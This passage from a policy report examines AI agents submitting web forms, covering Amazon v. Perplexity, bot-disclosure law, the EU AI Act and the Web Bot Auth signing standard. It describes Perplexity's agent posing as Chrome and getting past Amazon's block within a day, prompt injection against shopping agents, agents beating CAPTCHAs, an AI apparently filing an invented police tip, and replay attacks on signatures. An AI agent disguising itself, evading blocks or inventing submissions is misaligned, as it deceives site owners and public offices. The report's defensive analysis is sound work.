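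Xu and Li acknowledge that a malicious agent can pass this test too, and that a client could use a model once to gain access and then let a script do the rest. Their approach might reduce junk traffic to a search service, but it would be little use to a benefits agency, where a false claim does the same damage whether a script or a language model wrote it.

Other checks are closer to what a receiving system needs. A login can establish who the applicant is, and a message to their phone can confirm that they approved the submission. An operator's signature on a request can show whose agent sent it, and a limit per person works for both ticket sales and permits. These checks have their own drawbacks and gaps, but a person who uses an agent can pass them honestly.

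Some submissions still depend on what a particular person can do or has seen. An examiner wants to know what the candidate can do, and a police detective needs a witness who saw something. Even then, it may not matter who typed the words. A witness who can't write English well could reasonably ask an agent to write their account clearly, and a person who invented a sighting could type it themselves and pass a CAPTCHA. The form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com would do better to ask how the sender knows what they report.

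## Amazon v. Perplexity and the duty to say that an agent is an agent

A website that cannot reliably detect agents can require them to identify themselves. Amazon has had such a rule since at least May 2025. In November 2025 it sued under US anti-hacking laws against Perplexity, an AI search company whose shopping agent did not follow the rule. A federal appeals court held in August 2026 that Amazon would probably lose its claims under those laws, because the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon through the agent.

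### Amazon's rules and Perplexity's browser

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an agent as software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. Each request from an agent must include "Agent/" and the agent's name in its user-agent string. The agent must not imitate human typing, solve CAPTCHAs or get around measures meant to control agents, and it must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer. Amazon may restrict any agent at its discretion, and an agent must stay away if Amazon tells it to.

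According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026), the terms also confine agents to the public parts of the site. The May 2025 version contains no general ban on agents in customers' accounts, but it lets Amazon impose one.

Perplexity launched its Comet browser in July 2025 and made it free to everyone that October. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can search for and buy products while the user is logged in to Amazon. Comet sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome, so its requests looked to Amazon like those of a person using Chrome. Amazon argued that this broke industry standards, but the standards were less settled than its argument implied, since few products in the 2025 AI Agent Index gave websites a stable way to recognise them.

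*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, gives Amazon's version of what happened before the lawsuit. In late 2024 Perplexity placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed, and stopped when Amazon objected. In August 2025 Amazon noticed the Assistant and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused and Amazon blocked the Assistant, but within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the block. Amazon sent the letter on 31 October and sued four days later.

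### The March injunction

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation it had, obtained information from a protected computer by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

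On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. A court can make this temporary order before trial if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports that she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

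Chesney treated Amazon's authorisation as decisive. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), about a company that brought together people's accounts from several social networks. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the consent of Facebook's users was no longer enough once Facebook had told Power Ventures to stop. Amazon had also told Perplexity to stop. Amazon's employees had spent time worth well over $5,000 on tools to block and detect Comet, and Perplexity had made clear that it would carry on unless a court stopped it.

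The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon and required Perplexity to destroy customer data it had collected there. Chesney denied Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond. But the injunction never took effect. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit paused the order while it considered the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

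### Who "accesses" Amazon

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested an analogy in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity uses it to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy", he said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Under his analogy, Amazon would have had a good claim. On 4 August the panel rejected the analogy and vacated the injunction, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith.

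The panel started with the meaning of "access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court had read it as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, as Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains. The panel therefore had to decide who enters Amazon's servers when the Assistant buys something. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) follows the reasoning through these steps:

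1. Perplexity's computers do not contact Amazon's. The browser on the user's computer requests the page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the browser carries them out.
2. Perplexity does not enter Amazon by means of the Assistant either. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not the same as gaining entry, so the one who accesses Amazon is the user, with the Assistant's help.
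3. The Assistant cannot be the one who accesses Amazon, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" does so, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
4. Any remaining doubt favours Perplexity. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and under the rule of lenity courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The panel worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of customers who had helped Perplexity to get in.

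The technical description in the first step came from a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others. The panel said this brief "articulates the nature of the system most clearly", as EFF notes in its comment on the ruling.

The first step is hard to dispute on these facts, but the second is less secure. Someone who gives directions over the phone has not entered the building, but the listener can refuse to follow them. The Assistant, by contrast, carries out instructions from Perplexity's servers automatically, and the user may not be watching. Amazon similarly argued that Perplexity's servers actively direct the Assistant.

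This matters more for the California law, which also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed. The panel accepted that this law defines access more broadly, but held that the claim still failed because the user is the person who accesses Amazon or causes the access. This is the weaker part of the opinion, because a company whose servers determine each click seems closer to causing access than to gaining it.

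The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* rather than overruling it, because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. Since Perplexity had not accessed anything, the panel did not need to decide whether a customer's permission can override Amazon's refusal. A website can therefore still argue that its refusal prevails when an operator's own computers enter an account.

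### What the panel left open

*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The holding covers only the meaning of "access", and only for the Assistant's dealings with Amazon, on the evidence so far. It is a judgement about who is likely to win, so the trial court could reach a different result on fuller evidence.

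On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" for agents that enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August ruling therefore stands, and the panel has sent the case back to the district court.

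When an agent's browser runs in the cloud, the operator's computer contacts the website directly, so the agent may be in a different legal position from Comet. Cooley and Wilson Sonsini both warn AI companies that this could change the result. Meta's Muse appears to run mostly in the cloud, so it might get less protection than Comet. This gives operators a legal reason to run agents on users' own computers, where websites find them hardest to recognise.

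The ruling changes little for public forms that need no login. In an earlier case between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, the Ninth Circuit held that copying pages open to everyone probably does not violate the CFAA. The Philadelphia police would have had similar difficulty bringing a CFAA claim over their tip form, which invites anyone to write. Anthropic had also set the task and run the model itself, so a court could not have attributed the submission to a customer.

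Amazon may still have other claims. Wilson Sonsini lists trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here a server), interference with Amazon's contracts, and violation of the ban on bypassing technical protection for copyrighted works. For trespass, California courts generally require damage to the computer or its operation, and an agent that buys a coat damages neither. Interference with contract looks more promising because Perplexity knew about Amazon's terms and chose the user-agent string that Comet sends, which a customer can't easily change.

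Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) describes a California statute that prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The statute fits the panel's view that the Assistant is a tool, but it doesn't settle whether the operator or the user should pay for damage the tool causes.

### Control of the store and choice of tool

Amazon's strongest argument for identification is security. An agent that can buy things in a customer's account can be tricked into doing so by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Kaba cites reports of such weaknesses in Comet, including an attack that could steal a user's data with one click. Kaba also says Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility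 for their security. If an attacker places an order this way, the customer will probably complain to Amazon, which can investigate more easily if it knows that an agent placed the order.

Amazon also wants to control how customers see its store. It says it has spent billions of dollars helping them compare products by reviews, price and delivery time, and that the Assistant may miss the best offer or the chance to add an item to an existing delivery. An agent can also complete a purchase without the customer seeing any sponsored products, and Amazon earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026). A shop has a legitimate interest in how it displays and funds its service. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents news publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

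Eric Goldman, a law professor, argues in comments below McCarthy's article that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that website owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors. But he expects them to claim more power than they need.

Perplexity replied that customers have a right to use their accounts and should be free to choose the software they use to do so. It compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address and card number at the checkout. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" customers with advertising. An agent that ignores sponsored products may serve the customer better, but it also costs Amazon money.

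In their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the injunction against Perplexity. They urged the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation of the federal and California laws, according to the Knight Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. EFF says fear of a CFAA lawsuit already comes up often when it advises developers, including those who only make tools that others use to visit websites. If breaking a website's rules could count as hacking, any large company could write a rule against an unwelcome tool and use a criminal law to threaten its makers.

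The panel largely accepted these arguments when it weighed the harm on each side. It found Amazon's worry about poor purchases weak and abstract and its security concerns unconvincing. It also said that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Customers' freedom to choose a tool is a good argument against treating its maker as a hacker, but a weaker one against disclosure, because a customer can choose an agent and still let the shop know that an agent is placing the order. Disclosure still creates a practical problem for Perplexity. Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself and also let Amazon exclude it, so an agent that complies makes itself easy to block.

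A public office can require agents to identify themselves and promise, in the same published rule, not to refuse or delay a submission solely because an agent made it. The office gives up little by promising this, because it usually has no advertising to protect and has to serve the applicant anyway.

### Contracts and technical measures

Amazon can still enforce its terms against its own customers after the ruling. In a footnote that Goldman quotes, the panel said Amazon could "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users". Amazon's rules on agents apply to anyone who uses an agent on the site or allows or enables one to operate there. Amazon can cancel an order or close an account, which is much cheaper than a lawsuit.

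Since 14 August 2026, most new disputes between Amazon and its customers have had to go to private, individual arbitration after a 60-day attempt to settle. PPC Land points out that an arbitrator's decision about one customer's agent would not bind anyone in the next customer's case. The public may therefore learn little about whether these terms are enforceable.

Enforcing the terms this way can also be unfair, because most customers have never seen a user-agent string. Someone who loses an account over one is being punished for the operator's decision. The remedy is even less suitable for a public office. A shop may turn away customers who break its rules, but a benefits agency that closed a claim because the claimant's software sent the wrong text could deny them money they are entitled to.

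The August ruling doesn't require Amazon to let the Assistant in, so Amazon may also keep trying to block it. But Perplexity got past one block within a day, and a stricter block would stop more people who use the real Chrome. Any program can also copy the user-agent string that Amazon requires. Web Bot Auth, which the next section explains, lets an operator sign its agents' requests instead.

A check at the point of purchase would be more useful. Amazon could send the item, price and delivery address to the customer's phone and wait for approval before taking payment. This works whether or not Amazon knows that an agent is involved, and it would catch both an agent's mistakes and orders planted by an attacker. The message should go to a separate device, since an agent in the browser may be able to read the customer's email and approve the order itself. The check would briefly delay every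 customer's order, including those of customers who have never used an agent, so Amazon might limit it to large orders or new addresses.

Some operators already identify their agents voluntarily. In March 2026, Google added "Google-Agent" to its public list of crawlers to identify browsing done at a user's request. A website can encourage this by giving identified agents higher limits, but it should still expect that the operators with the most to hide won't identify theirs.

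### California's bot law

California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, often called a bot disclosure law, has been in force since July 2019. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to communicate or interact with another person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or purchase or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable, but the Act does not require every bot to disclose itself.

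The law might apply to a web form even though a form is not a person, because the law's definition of a person includes companies and other organisations. A lawyer could therefore argue that an agent on Amazon's checkout page is interacting with Amazon.

The other requirements are harder to meet. The law defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all or almost all automated, so a customer's own Amazon account that an agent uses now and then would not usually qualify. An agent that orders a coat and pays for it has told Amazon nothing false about the order, even if its user-agent string is misleading. The law would be more likely to apply if someone set up an account solely for an agent and had the agent invent a story to get a discount.

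The law does not cover most submissions to government. A false police tip or an application for a visa or parking permit involves neither the kind of commercial transaction the law covers nor a vote in an election. The law would probably not cover even a large number of invented comments on a proposed regulation, because a public consultation is not an election.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph covers AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

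A shopping agent most clearly interacts with its user, who already knows what it is. When an agent submits a form, a server receives and checks the data. An official may read the submission days later, but it would be a stretch to say that the official interacts "directly" with the agent. The argument for direct interaction is stronger if the agent then answers the official's questions by email or chat, and stronger still if the provider designed it to do so.

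| What the agent does | California's bot law | Article 50, first paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a coat through a shop's checkout page | Probably no duty, if the order is genuine | Probably no duty to the shop |
| Sends an invented tip through a police form | No duty, as there is no sale or election | Probably no duty |
| Poses as a person while negotiating a price with a seller by chat | Must disclose if it also deceives the seller about the deal | Must disclose, if the provider intended such conversations |
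| Answers a caseworker's questions about a benefit claim | Probably no duty | Probably must disclose, on the same condition |

The table assumes that each law applies in the place concerned. It is also based on an interpretation of the laws' wording, and a court or regulator might read "interact" more broadly.

The second paragraph of Article 50 could sometimes help a receiving system, because it requires providers of AI systems that generate text to mark it, as far as technically feasible, so that software can detect that it is artificial. A long account of an invented sighting might carry such a mark if the agent's model wrote it, but a name, a date or a ticked box is too short to carry one. The mark also would not show who sent the form or whether the account is true, because an applicant might have asked a model to improve their English when describing something that really happened.

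The two laws also require a different kind of disclosure from the one Amazon wants. California requires it to be clear and conspicuous to the people the bot deals with, and Article 50 requires that people be clearly informed by the first interaction. A user-agent string reaches only the server, so an agent could follow Amazon's rule and still not tell a human seller what it is. A visible sentence in a chat window would inform the seller but be of little use to software that sorts incoming forms.

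US Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would create a federal framework for agents used by consumers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In the meantime, a receiving system can ask on its form, "Did an AI agent fill in or send any part of this form?", with a note that the answer will not affect the applicant's rights. Someone who dictates answers or never uses a mouse can truthfully say no, without having to pass an automated check. On a US federal form, a person who knowingly gives a false answer may be committing a crime if the answer matters to the agency's decision. That threat has little effect if the agent ticked the box and the user never saw it, so the office should repeat the answer in the confirmation it sends to the applicant.

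## Web Bot Auth: requests signed by the agent's operator

Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard that lets an operator sign the requests its agents send, so a receiving system can check where they came from. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has had a working group on it since October 2025. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the version the group adopted in September 2026. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

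### Why user-agent strings and address lists fail

Any program can send any user-agent string, so the name in it doesn't prove who sent the request. Honest operators may also have their agents send a browser's name. Meunier and Major point out that an agent built on Chromium may identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced text in AI systems' output back to the website visits that had collected it. For six of the 18 systems with usable data, some of those visits used an ordinary browser's user-agent string. Some of the six may have taken the text from search results, so this doesn't prove that all of them disguised themselves.

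A filter on user-agent strings therefore mainly stops agents that identify themselves accurately. Fayolle and colleagues tested such filters on purpose-built sites, both alone and combined with defences such as CAPTCHAs, and found that some agents got past every defence tested.

An operator can also publish the network addresses its agents use. These are harder to fake than a name, but most operators rent them from cloud companies, which publish the same addresses in their own lists, so there is little to connect an address to the company renting it. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, and a previous owner may have left it with a bad reputation. Address lists also can't cover an agent that runs on its user's computer and uses a home connection.

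A third option is for the operator to agree a secret password with each website. This works between a few partners, but no operator could do it with every council and shop its users might visit.

### How an operator signs a request

In public-key cryptography, an operator creates a private key and a matching public key, keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, but can't use the public key to sign another.

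Under Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes its public keys in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own domain. To replace a key, the operator adds the new one to the file before removing the old one. Websites can still identify the operator because the file's location stays the same.

The agent then adds three headers, which are lines of information sent ahead of a request's content:

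- `Signature-Agent` gives the location of the operator's keys.
- `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with details such as when it expires.
- `Signature` contains the signature itself.

The signature must cover the `Signature-Agent` entry and either the receiving site's domain name (`@authority`) or the full address of the page (`@target-uri`). Four parameters are required. `created` and `expires` set when the signature starts and stops being valid, and Meunier and Major recommend a validity period of no more than 24 hours. `keyid` is a fingerprint of the public key, and `tag` must be "web-bot-auth".

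This is how an agent might sign the parking permit application from the first section. The names are invented, and the long values are shortened.

```
POST /permits/renew HTTP/1.1
Host: council.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Content-Digest: sha-256=:9f3K...=:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
   "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
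   ;created=1796464800;expires=1796465100
   ;keyid="poqk...r0U";nonce="b7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0...=:

zone=B&plate=AB12CDE&months=12
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `POST /permits/renew` | The agent is sending data to the permit renewal page |
| `Content-Digest` | A hash, or short fingerprint, of the form data in the last line |
| `Signature-Agent` | The operator's domain, where the council can find the public key |
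| The list in brackets | The signature covers the method (`POST`), the council's domain, the page, the hash and the operator's domain |
| `created` and `expires` | The agent signed at 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026, and the signature lasts five minutes |
| `nonce` | An optional random value that the agent should use only once |
| The last line | The resident wants a 12-month permit for zone B |

The council's server checks the request in this order:

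1. It reads the three headers, and can reject the request if they are malformed.
2. It ignores any signature with a different tag.
3. It looks for a stored key that matches both the operator's address and the `keyid`. If it has none, it fetches the directory.
4. It uses the key to check the signature against the covered parts of the request, and confirms that the signature has not expired.
5. If the signature covers `Content-Digest`, the server hashes the form data it received and compares the result with the header.

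In the third step, the server has to match the address as well as the key. Otherwise an attacker could get the server to store a key from the attacker's domain, then sign a request with that key while claiming to be OpenAI. Because the sender chooses the address, the server should also refuse to fetch from addresses inside the council's own network and limit the size of the file.

The result of a signature check can be verified, invalid or unverified. A request is unverified if, for example, the operator's directory is offline and the council has no stored copy. The council should then treat it like any unsigned request. If it refused unverified requests, a fault at one operator could shut out thousands of residents.

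A small council can leave these checks to a company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and can pass on the result. The council should ask for that result with each submission and store it with the record, so that it can later find everything one operator's agents sent.

### Whether the signature protects the form

The example covers more than the draft requires. A signature that meets the minimum can cover only the council's domain and the operator's address, leaving out the page, the method and the form data. Anyone who obtains the signed headers can attach them to a different request to the same website until the signature expires. An agent might sign a request to read the council's opening hours, and an attacker could reuse that signature to apply for a permit in someone else's name.

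The attacker first has to obtain the headers. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so an eavesdropper on the network can't easily read them, but they may be visible to a company that handles the site's traffic, someone with access to the server's logs, or the user of an agent that runs locally.

Meunier and Major don't require the hash because most automated requests only fetch a page, and hashing would force agents to have all their content ready before sending any of it. These reasons make sense for a search crawler, but they are poor reasons to leave a permit application unprotected, since the form is usually short and its content is what matters.

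When the signature covers `Content-Digest`, the council can detect any change to the parking zone by carrying out the fifth check. The signature covers the hash in the header, so it remains valid even if someone changes the form data below the header. A server that checks only the signature would accept the altered form.

If a signature doesn't cover enough of a request, the server can refuse the request and return an `Accept-Signature` header listing the parts that must be signed. For signed forms, a public office should require the signature to cover the method, page and hash, and to expire within a few minutes.

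### Replay and stolen keys

Even with the hash, an attacker can resend a signed application, which is called a replay. All five checks succeed each time because the content is unchanged. Replaying a permit application does little harm, but replaying a payment might.

The nonce helps if the server records each one and refuses any it has already seen. The server has to check and record the nonce in a single step, or two copies of a request that arrive together could both get through. Many web forms already contain a hidden one-time code that serves the same purpose, as long as the signature covers the form data. In the August 2026 version, Meunier and Major advised agents to include a nonce, but the September version leaves this to the older signature standard that Web Bot Auth is based on.

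A week after the working group began, Patton (2025) of Cloudflare wrote that he and Jonathan Hoyland were concerned that this kind of signature might not be secure enough. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that it would be useless on any other connection. The September draft instead works entirely within the web request. This makes it easier to use when another company handles the council's traffic, since the agent's encrypted connection may end at that company's servers. However, it leaves more of the protection against replay to the receiving system.

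A stolen private key is worse than a captured signature, because the thief can sign new requests with any content. Short expiry times limit the reuse of a captured signature, but they don't prevent this. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but websites will accept it until they refresh their stored copies, and there is no way to revoke it sooner. The example directory in the draft lets websites keep a copy for a day.

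Private keys are harder to protect when the agent runs on the user's computer, as Perplexity's Comet does. The operator must either put a private key on every user's computer, where someone could copy it, or have its own servers sign each request. An operator whose agents run in the cloud can keep the key on machines it controls.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a particular address signed the covered parts of the request. If the address is on a domain the council knows to be OpenAI's, the council can reasonably treat the request as coming from OpenAI's agent. If the domain is unfamiliar, the council has learned only that the sender controls it. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, then move to another domain when websites start blocking the first. Meunier and Major acknowledge this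 and write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

The draft also lets operators publish keys at an ordinary web address instead of the fixed location. On a website that hosts many people's pages, a user could then publish a key under the host's domain. A council that wants to know which company it is dealing with should accept only the fixed location, which is reserved for whoever runs the domain.

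The signature doesn't identify the user or show what the user authorised. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page excludes authenticating end users from the group's work, along with reputation scores and a vocabulary for bots' intentions. The council still needs a login and either a confirmation or some form of delegation, which the next section covers.

If the Philadelphia tip had been signed, the police would have known that it came from an Anthropic model and could have contacted the company straight away. The signature would not have shown that the sighting was invented. If the visa applications had been signed, the State Department could have found all 20 as soon as Anthropic called, and perhaps asked the company about them earlier.

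Signatures also let a site limit how many submissions it accepts from each operator, but a single operator may serve millions of people. If a benefits office accepted only 100 applications a day from one operator's agents, it would turn away the 101st claimant because 100 other people had applied first. A limit per operator works better for stopping a sudden fault, such as an agent that submits the same form every second, and the office should offer affected claimants another way to apply.

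### From a Cloudflare proposal to an IETF draft

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025), published in May 2025, is an early version of Web Bot Auth. It was informational and not meant to become a standard, and it did not require agents to say where their keys were. That July, the IETF held a session on whether to start a working group. A summary of the session, *webbotauth* (2025), lists use cases presented by Cloudflare, the BBC, Google, OpenAI and others.

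The IETF approved the group's charter on 23 October 2025. The group was due to submit its authentication standard for approval in April 2026 and its operating advice in August. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) page records the first working-group draft on 1 September, so the group missed its April date. By then Meunier and Major had merged two earlier drafts, and the `Signature-Agent` header had become compulsory. The document is now intended to become a standard, but its details may still change.

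Companies have not waited for the final version. According to Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, OpenAI signed the requests of Operator, its earlier browsing agent, and published a key directory. The signature covered the method, page, domain and agent fields. That list doesn't include the form data, so the signature would have shown that OpenAI's agent had sent something to a particular page, but it would not have protected the submitted data from changes.

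NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes* reports that Google also publishes a key directory. *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol, describes Google's signing for Google-Agent as experimental. Raman's *AWS Just Backed Signed Bot Traffic. Here's How HTTP Message Signatures Work* reports that Amazon's cloud division offers signing as a preview in the browser it rents to agent developers. Amazon is therefore helping other companies' agents identify themselves while fighting Perplexity over an agent that does not identify itself.

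The same guide says Cloudflare, Vercel and Amazon's web firewall can check signatures. Xu and Li note that Cloudflare also runs a programme for signed agents. These sources don't give the share of agents' form submissions that are signed, but designers should expect most to arrive unsigned for now.

### Other ways to identify an agent

Other proposals would tell the receiving system things that a signature leaves out.

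| Proposal | What the receiving system learns | How it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which domain's key signed the request | With the public key in the operator's directory |
| Self-declared headers | The agent's name, the kind of user and the purpose | With a signature for the name, but the purpose rests on trust |
| IDs for AI systems | Which session of which system is acting, and its record | With a signature from whoever issued the ID |
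| Proof-of-Agentness | Whether a language model took part | With a reading test or the visitor's behaviour |

Bandara and colleagues propose headers in which agents describe themselves. `Agent-Identity` names the agent, `Agent-Represents` states whether its user is anonymous, logged in or a subscriber, and `Agent-Intent` gives a purpose such as "personal-use", "search" or "training". Two more headers carry proof of delegation and the rate limit the agent expects. Websites that don't recognise the headers can ignore them, so operators could start using them immediately.

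Because anyone could fake these headers, the proposal suggests signing the agent's name. But a signature on "personal-use" would prove only that the operator wrote it. The list of purposes also suits publishers more than public offices, because it distinguishes a reader from a company training a model but not a genuine benefit claim from a false one. The proposal includes no experimental test. Its most useful parts could be used with Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent add further headers and cover them with the same signature.

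*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. The ID could link to safety tests, earlier incidents or, where the stakes are high, the user's identity. If an agent started other agents to help it, their IDs could point back to the first. An investigator who found 20 strange visa applications could then tell whether they all came from the same session.

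An agent's ID is much more useful than its operator's name for tracing an error, but it also reveals more about users. An ID is reliable only if nobody can alter it in transit, issue a false one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and signatures address the first two problems. The third is harder to prevent and requires the operator to link the ID securely to what the agent sends.

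Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials of IDs, mainly where agents make payments or contact people. They suggest that services still accept requests without IDs but limit their rate. In later work on agent infrastructure, they add that services that also deal with people and ordinary software would find it hard to require IDs, and that attackers could use IDs to single out particular agents and their users.

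Proof-of-Agentness, the reversed CAPTCHA described earlier, tests for a language model but doesn't identify anyone. Xu and Li generate each puzzle's report, about 800 words long, from stored facts, so their program can work out the answer without a language model. The eight models tested typically took 1.4 to 6.1 seconds to answer, while the server took about a third of a millisecond to create and check a test.

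Their behaviour test used 720 visits to a test shop by twelve people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent. On average, four classifiers labelled 95.8% of test visits correctly. Their only mistakes were confusing bots with agents. The weakest classifier labelled 47 of 360 bot visits as agents, so a service using it to admit agents would also have admitted about one in eight bot visits.

Xu and Li combine the evidence into a score from 0 to 100. A visitor scores 100 if it passes the reading test or has a verified agent declaration. Giving full marks for the declaration alone undermines the purpose of the score because, as Xu and Li acknowledge, a simple script can sign requests with an operator's key without using a language model.

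### Control by a few network companies

The main political objection is that signing could let a few companies decide which agents can use the web. Cloudflare helped write the draft, sells protection against bots, and served 22.7% of websites in May 2026, according to figures cited by Fayolle and colleagues. If it accepts only operators on its own list, a new operator with a valid signature may be unable to reach a large part of the web.

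The working group's *DRAFT Charter* already warned against new "choke points" around the identity of programs other than browsers, and the approved charter tells the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". The protocol doesn't need a central authority. An operator can publish a directory without asking permission, and a website can check it without an agreement with the operator or Cloudflare.

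This is a good answer for the protocol itself, but control can still come from the lists and default settings that websites use with it. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) found that a few intermediaries were responsible for most refusals of AI agents. When a site refused an AI system's page-fetching program, its robots.txt file did not announce the refusal in 88% of cases. A public office that buys protection from such an intermediary should therefore write its own rule on agents and check that the intermediary's settings follow it.

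### Anonymity

Signing also makes agents less anonymous, which Meunier and Major accept. They say an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should not use the protocol, and they advise against keys tied to one person. When a large company signs for all its users, a website can't use the signature to tell those users apart.

A signature may identify someone who runs an agent from their own domain. A large operator's signature can also put a user at risk, because the police can learn from it which company to ask for the user's account details. A witness who sends an anonymous tip through a commercial agent may not realise this. An organisation that promises anonymity for tips should discard the signatures or warn people before they send anything.

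The draft treats a missing signature as no evidence about the sender, which limits the pressure on people who don't sign. That protection will last only while websites follow the draft. If websites began to require signatures for ordinary forms, people using normal browsers would be shut out too.

### Why an operator would sign

The remaining objection, illustrated by Perplexity's dispute with Amazon, is that an operator has little reason to sign requests if signing makes its agents easier to block. To measure how often sites refuse agents that identify themselves honestly, Chen and colleagues requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites, changing only the user-agent string. Sites that served an ordinary browser refused 18–28% of requests bearing the names of AI systems, compared with 5.7% for an invented research bot and 0.5% for the Firefox browser.

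The researchers then used an official Claude page-fetching program. Its requests came from an address on Anthropic's published list, so websites could confirm its name. It received 77% of the pages that websites had refused to send to the researchers' unverified copy. This suggests that an agent that names itself gets many more pages if websites can verify the name.

But the other 23% still refused the verified program, even though an ordinary browser could open all of those pages. A program could therefore still open more pages by posing as a browser than by proving its identity. The study verified the program by published addresses, not signatures, and tested only whether pages opened, excluding login and shopping-cart pages. Websites may be stricter about who can submit a form.

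Receiving systems can make signing more attractive. A shop can let signed agents skip CAPTCHAs or send more requests. A public office has to be more careful, because deciding an agent's application faster than one filled in by hand would be unfair. Besides promising not to refuse agents, as suggested earlier, it can offer to contact operators who sign about a fault before blocking them. This would encourage signing without disadvantaging people who apply without an agent.

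## Published rules and limited credentials: agent-permissions.json and delegated access

An operator's signature identifies whose agent is on a council's website, but doesn't specify what the agent may do there. The council can publish rules and hope that agents follow them, or it can give each agent a limited credential and refuse anything the credential doesn't cover.

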